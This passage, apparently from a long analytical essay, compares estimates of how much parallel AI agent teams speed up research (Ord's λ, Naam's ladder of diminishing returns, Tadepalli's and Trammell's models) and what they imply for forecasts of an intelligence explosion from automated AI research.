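Ord's measure also treats tokens per agent as a measure of time, although agents often wait for one another. For example, Zarov and colleagues' teams of up to nine agents scored about the same as a single agent that wrote as many tokens in total, so λ would be 1 on Ord's measure. But the teams took a third of the calculated time rather than a ninth, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5 for a full team of nine. Anthropic's three agents were 1.8 times as fast as one on ProgramBench, which gives a λ of 0.54 based on elapsed time.

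λ may rise as AI companies get better at training agents to work together. Understanding AI suggests that it could also be higher for AI research than for other work, because AI research often involves long tasks with checkable progress, and the paper from Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams helped most on such tasks. Ord had hoped to find a lower value, because a low λ would make it less likely that AI systems could improve their successors at an ever faster rate.

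Understanding AI also reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown doesn't expect AI research to speed up a hundredfold any time soon, but doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up. On Ord's figures, a threefold speed-up takes five to nine times as many researchers, and a hundredfold one takes between 720 and 10,000 times as many. OpenAI can already run 10,000 agents at once, so if research needed only agents, a hundredfold speed-up might be close. Brown's much lower figure makes sense if λ falls as teams grow, or if the agents spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

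### Naam's ladder of diminishing returns

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. He agrees that agents working in parallel can solve many problems sooner, but argues that they do much less to solve harder ones. He arranges the possible returns to extra agents, or to any other input, on a ladder.

Returns are strongest when doubling the input more than doubles the output. Next is the case where doubling the input exactly doubles the output, as can happen when the jobs are independent. Power laws with an exponent below 1 give weaker returns. Doubling the output takes 4 times the input with an exponent of 0.5, 32 times with 0.2, and 1,024 times with 0.1. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, with each tenfold increase in input adding the same number of points. In the weakest case, each successive tenfold increase adds less than the one before,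 and the output may stop rising altogether.

The rungs differ little at first. In the table's example, one agent produces 1 unit and two agents produce 1.41 units on every rung shown. In the last column, each doubling of the number of agents adds half as much output as the one before.

| Agents | Linear | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Logarithmic | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
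| 10 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 42 | 10 | 3.8 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 4,100 | 100 | 6.5 | 1.83 |
| 1 billion | 410 million | 32,000 | 13 | 1.83 |

Naam thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams belong on the bottom two rungs. He contrasts them with the assumptions in models of self-improving AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.4, so 100 times the labour would give about 570 times the pace. λ can be above 1 only if each researcher becomes more productive as others join.

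Naam also cites OpenAI's own research as evidence that heavier use of AI adds far less useful work than one might expect. Token use per researcher at the company rose to 124 times its earlier level, while experiments per researcher rose only 60%. A power law relating the two would have an exponent of about 0.1. This isn't an estimate of λ, though, because researchers may have used the tokens for other things, and a shortage of chips could have limited the number of experiments. Experiments planned with an AI agent's help might also be more useful than earlier ones.

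Naam predicts that, without breakthroughs in how agents divide up problems, even millions or billions of copies of today's AI models will not make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. He expects self-improving AI to need new concepts, and thinks parallel agents are better at searching through known options than at finding such concepts. His charts compare the experiments with the models at 100 agents, then extend both to a billion. At a billion agents, the models' gains are orders of magnitude larger than the experiments', but the extension goes to ten million times as many agents as the first chart. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that returns may change.

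### Whether Ord and Naam disagree

Ord's λ describes a power law and Naam's ladder describes a logarithmic curve, but both can be right about the same experiment because they describe different quantities. Ord measures how much work a lone agent would need to match a team, while Naam looks at how much harder a problem the team can solve.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe recent evaluations in which an agent's overall success rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the tokens it uses in sequence. Suppose that a lone agent with T tokens scores a + b log T, where a and b are constants. If N agents with T tokens each are equivalent to one agent with N^λ × T, the team scores

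a + b log(N^λ × T) = a + b log T + λb log N.

The team's score is therefore logarithmic in the number of agents, even though Ord's power law holds exactly. If a lone agent gains ten points from ten times as many tokens, a team gains five to seven points from ten times as many agents. A billion agents would score 45 to 63 points more than one agent, if the scale went that high. The gain per agent is small, but a lone agent would also need an enormous number of extra tokens to gain as much.

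The difference is even sharper for separate attempts. When scores are normally distributed, each tenfold increase in attempts raises the best score by less than the one before, which puts separate attempts on Naam's lowest rung. But N workers complete N independent attempts N times as fast as one worker making them in sequence, so λ is 1 for speed.

The result depends on which lone worker the parallel workers are compared with. Ord compares them with an agent that uses more tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues find that running longer and running more attempts are not interchangeable, because the number of tokens a given task takes varies little between attempts on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that half of all attempts at a task succeed within 100,000 tokens. If the standard deviation is only a factor of two, an attempt with 10,000 tokens almost never succeeds, and the chance that at least one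 of ten such attempts succeeds is below 1%. If the standard deviation were a factor of ten, that chance would be 82%, compared with 50% for one attempt with 100,000 tokens. So λ can be close to zero for one task and above 1 for another, even with the same model.

Ord and Naam do disagree if Naam's lowest rung is right and lone agents would keep improving with more tokens. If λ is constant and a lone agent's score rises logarithmically, going from 10 agents to 100 should add as many points as going from one to 10. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, it added much less. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried larger teams, scores fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Unless that fall was due to chance, it can't happen with any positive constant λ. In Agensh, the pandoc score rose by about 2.5 points per doubling of agent-hours up to 128 agents and by about 1.5 points after that.

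These results favour Naam on very large teams. They don't contradict Ord's estimate for smaller teams, since Amdahl's law and Trammell's limit both predict that λ will fall as a team grows. The evidence is limited because few experiments have used very large teams.

A second disagreement is over whether a benchmark score can stand in for the pace of research. Naam takes slow gains in score as a sign that extra agents would do little to speed up AI research. But the growth in the economists' equation is a pace, unlike a score, which partly depends on which problems the test's designers chose. If a test has ten problems that take about an hour of work, ten that take about ten hours and ten that take about 100, a worker who becomes ten times as fast will solve only about ten more by the same deadline.

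Naam's inference is stronger if progress in AI depends on a few very hard ideas. Running ordinary experiments ten times as fast would then help only until researchers had exhausted the existing ideas, as the Polymath group nearly had before Maynard's new method. The equation represents such breakthroughs as smooth growth, so it describes an industry over decades better than it describes a single laboratory waiting for an idea.

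Trammell suggests a more direct test, which is to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. He warns that researchers would have to separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In the earlier example, with β at 1 and improvement starting at 2% a year, one group doubles the technology in 50 years. If λ is exactly 1, a group 100 times as large makes it 101 times as good in the same time, which is 6.7 doublings. Someone who counted doublings would conclude that the larger group was only 6.7 times as fast and that λ was 0.41. To find the true value, they would have to time each group's first doubling, which takes 50 years for the smaller group and six months for the larger one.

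## When faster research raises later limits

Most experiments on agent teams give both sides the same model and tools throughout. In research outside these experiments, models and tools soon change. A laboratory that finishes a better microscope in March can use it in every experiment from April, while a slower laboratory is still using the old one. By December, the faster laboratory may have seen things that no amount of time with the old microscope would have revealed.

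In this way, speed at one stage can raise the method limit at the next. But the slower laboratory will eventually get its own new microscope and, if both carry on for long enough, see the same things. The difference is permanent only if something stops the slower laboratory first, such as the end of its grant. Otherwise, the faster laboratory gets better results by a given date, but the best result the slower one could eventually reach is the same.

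AI research is unusual because the agents are working on their own successors. Noam Brown attributed the Navier–Stokes proof mostly to the model. If he is right, the most valuable thing a large team of agents can do may be to help develop the next model sooner.

### One turn of the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intelligence explosion* to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. The paper, which has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, focuses on software, meaning the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to build AI. A company can use a software improvement almost immediately, but it can't use a better chip until factories produce it.

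Suppose agents at an AI company find a way to run their own model with half as much computation. The company installs it that week, and the same chips now run twice as many agents. They look for the next improvement, which will be harder to find because the easiest one has already been found. Some of the new agents will also duplicate one another's work. Progress is speeding up if the second halving takes less time than the first, and slowing down if it takes longer, although the software still improves in that case.

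The workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. They assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort each wrote about 3.5 million tokens a day, and at that rate the same capacity would support just under three million agents.

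### More agents, or agents that can do more

If the cost of running a model halves, the same budget can run more agents, but none of them becomes more capable. Other improvements let agents do work that only people could do before. Tadepalli argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that a self-sustaining acceleration needs both kinds of improvement, and that rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

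Standard growth models measure research in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, notes that these models imply some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and instead divides AI research into tasks. AI can do a share *a* of them, and people have to do the rest. Because the tasks depend on one another, falling behind on some holds back the whole project.

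Two limits follow. Let L be the number of human researchers, and let X be the number of researchers that the agents are worth on the tasks they can do. Total research output, also counted in researchers, can't exceed L + X, however versatile the agents are. It also can't exceed

L/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ)),

however many agents there are. Here σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, it can't do so at all, and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law with the human share in place of the serial share. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. The table shows how many times an unlimited supply of agents could multiply the output of the human staff.

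| Share of the work AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 62 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

If AI can do only half the work, research can become at most about six times as productive, however many agents are used. Raising the share to 90% raises that limit about 60-fold. But if a company had only enough computing power to match its human staff, agents that could do every task would just double its output.

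Tadepalli defines capability and efficiency slightly differently from everyday usage. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency covers anything that gets more out of the same computing power on those tasks, whether by improving the work or by using less computing power for each task. An agent that learned to choose research directions better than any person would therefore count as more efficient, not more capable.

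Tadepalli judges whether efficiency and capability are improving fast enough by comparing their growth with that of research staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. It has to be above 1 for the agents gained in one round to offset the harder search in the next. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The equivalent return for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

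The capability estimate relies on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. AI may take over real research more slowly, because the test tasks have clearer goals than real research.

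Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations that varied the inputs. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are uncertain and come from past AI development. The return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9% to more than threefold a year.

Whether the efficiency return is above or below 1 could depend on how well large teams work. Part of the value of greater efficiency comes from running more agents, and that part depends on λ. If λ fell from 0.70 to 0.65 and nothing else changed, the return would drop from 1.07 to just below 1. The experiments with very large teams suggest that λ may fall much further as teams grow.

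### What forecasts assume about extra researchers

Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought starts when AI can do all AI research and holds hardware constant. Its conclusion depends on a similar return, usually written r, which equals λ/β. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4. If r = 1, doubling all the research done so far makes software twice as efficient, and if r = 4, it makes software 16 times as efficient. The report's model treats research effort as a single quantity, so a thousand more copies of an agent can count the same as a smaller number of better ones.

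Chan and colleagues use estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. Naam attributes to them the figure that software improves 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. That figure doesn't appear in the paper, but it follows from the supplement, where the central estimates of λ for the three areas average 1.40, and 2^1.40 is 2.64. The supplement's average for β is 1.01.

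Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1, and Ord's estimate for AI agents is at most half of 1.40. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r may be too high, because researchers' computing power grew over the same period and may account for some of the progress. They also note that the underlying study measured research labour by counting people who had published in each area. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1.

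To see what λ does in the loop, suppose that AI has taken over all the research and that the number of agents, S, rises in proportion to the efficiency of the software, A. The economists' equation, in which growth equals αS^λ A^(−β), then becomes

growth proportional to A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. With Chan and colleagues' values, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

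Under this equation, a company that starts with 100 times as many agents follows the same path 100^λ times as fast. The extra agents can't turn a loop that slows down into one that speeds up, because that depends only on whether λ is greater than β.

A lower λ could affect the forecast in two ways. First, it is quite possible that Chan and colleagues have the right ratio of λ to β but the wrong value for each, because little more than the ratio can be estimated from growth rates alone. The table keeps their ratio and changes λ.

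| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 87% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 |

With Ord's range for λ, the same acceleration takes about two to two and a half times as long. Alternatively, β may really be 1.01, but λ may be lower for AI agents than for the researchers in the historical data, perhaps because copies of one model duplicate more of each other's work. With β at 1.01 and λ at 0.7, each doubling takes 24% longer than the last, and progress never accelerates. We can't tell from data on human researchers which possibility is right.

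### A limit on how much research a company can use

In all of these models, the pace of research keeps rising as long as the number of researchers does. Trammell instead puts a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If his robot factory has only enough for 200 engineers to do in each round of improvements, another 200 won't make it improve any faster. In his model,

effective research = the smaller of S and P,

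where S is the raw research effort and P is the amount of effort that current parallelization technology can put to use. A good simulator of the factory might raise P from 200 to 2,000. Better robots might later let the owners redesign and rebuild the whole factory much more quickly. P is therefore not a fixed physical limit, but someone has to do the research that raises it.

Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI does AI research:

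- P grows at least as fast as research effort. It never holds research back, and the usual forecasts stand.
- P grows faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research effort. Progress still accelerates, but less quickly than in the usual forecasts.
- P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

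If software had historically improved more slowly than research effort grew, Trammell's model would rule out an explosion on a fixed stock of hardware, just as the older models do. The data suggest that software improved faster. In the older models that is enough to predict an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how fast P grows.

Some research must happen in sequence because there are too many possible experiments to run them all at once and keep the best result. Researchers have to use earlier results to choose what to try next. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

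Trammell expects P to be higher for AI researchers than for people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share their records. He also expects that AI researchers, unlike people, won't leave to start a competitor. He calls the similarity of today's agents a severe limitation, but thinks it may be temporary. Artificial neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so developers could eventually train teams of agents that differ more than human researchers do. For now, mixing different models helps only modestly, as Tang and Yang found.

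Some evidence suggests that developers can raise P through training. Zarov and colleagues' model, which they had trained to work in organisations, usually gained from teamwork, while two models without that training usually lost. But these were different models, so the training may not explain the difference, and a result from a team of nine may not hold for a team of a million. Nobody has measured how quickly P rises as AI improves, which we would need to know to choose between Trammell's three cases.

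### Waiting for experiments

More agents may not be able to speed up the experiments that AI research also depends on. According to 许, Brown said that progress in mathematics depends almost entirely on thinking, while machine learning also needs experiments, many of which have to run one after another. He doubted there would be a hundredfold speed-up overnight. He thought even a threefold speed-up would be enormous, and he wouldn't rule out one as small as 50% or as large as tenfold.

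These figures correspond to different shares of a project's time that agents can't shorten. If waiting for experiments takes up a third of the original time and agents do everything else instantly, the project runs three times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting can take up at most a tenth of the original time. If it takes up two-thirds, the speed-up is at most 50%.

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest that companies could avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Eth and Davidson argue that training runs could also become shorter as the loop goes on, because better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient in the past. But a company that uses these savings to train a larger model will wait as long as before.

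Experiments need computing power as well as time. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another report from Forethought, Davidson and Houlden model software progress with separate inputs for thinking and experiments, and hold the computing power for experiments constant. Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether this computing power is a bottleneck. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but it may be possible if small experiments predict the behaviour of large models well enough. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect this constraint.

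Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with five AI researchers about the effects of automating their work. Given a scenario with 900 times as much thinking, they saw computing power for experiments as a likely bottleneck. In SkyPilot's test, one agent kept 16 GPUs busy with fairly small experiments. At that ratio, a million agents would need 16 million GPUs, in addition to the chips that run the agents.

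The limited evidence from AI companies suggests that research has become about twice as fast so far. OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, the total workforce would be 4.1 times the human one. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, that would make research 2 to 2.7 times as fast. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so this doesn't mean eight times as much research. But if the new code is as good as the old, METR's models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output.

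Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, discusses a later METR study of Anthropic. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics objected that Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public report, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that more computing power for training hadn't caused the acceleration. But AI companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run models, including the agents that help with research. A large increase in agent work may therefore have produced a fairly modest gain in speed.

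Even if the pace really doubled, that wouldn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so.

### From more agents to better results by a date

Patel calculated that the 130 billion tokens in the Navier–Stokes effort equaled 4,000 years of full-time thinking by one person. Dividing 4,000 years by 88 hours gives a speed-up of about 400,000. This figure compares amounts of thinking, while a forecaster predicting what AI research will achieve by a certain date needs to know how many rounds of improvement will fit before then.

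Suppose a company takes six months to produce each new model, with three months of design and engineering followed by three months of training. Each model is 20% better than the last on some open-ended measure. Suppose also that λ is 0.6 for the design work. With 100 times as many agents, the design work takes less than a week, but the training still takes three months because extra agents can't shorten it. The table shows where the company would be after two years, counting only finished models.

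| Workforce and training | Months per model | Models finished in two years | Result, with today's model as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's workforce | 6.0 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 100 times as many agents | 3.2 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 times as many agents | 3.0 | 7 | 3.6 |
| 100 times as many agents, training takes half as long | 1.7 | 14 | 12.8 |

The first hundredfold increase in agents raises the two-year result from 2.1 to 3.6. The second adds nothing, because the company already spends nearly all its time on training. Halving the training time raises the result far more. Today's workforce would also reach 3.6 with its seventh model, but only after three and a half years.

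The assumption of a steady 20% is crude. More agents might find bigger improvements for each new model, but ideas get harder to find as the models improve. A forecaster should estimate the gain per model separately from the time each model takes, because extra agents can affect either.

The right method also depends on the result being forecast. If today's model could reach it with enough time, as seems to be true of many programs in ProgramBench, the forecaster can estimate how long one agent would need and divide by a realistic speed-up for the team. If even a large and varied team of today's agents would stall below the target, the date depends on when a sufficiently capable model arrives, and extra agents help only if they make that model arrive sooner.

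Outsiders lack most of the information needed for such a forecast. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much training runs and experiments hold back their progress, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. With that information, a forecaster could replace the invented three months of design and three months of training with real figures.
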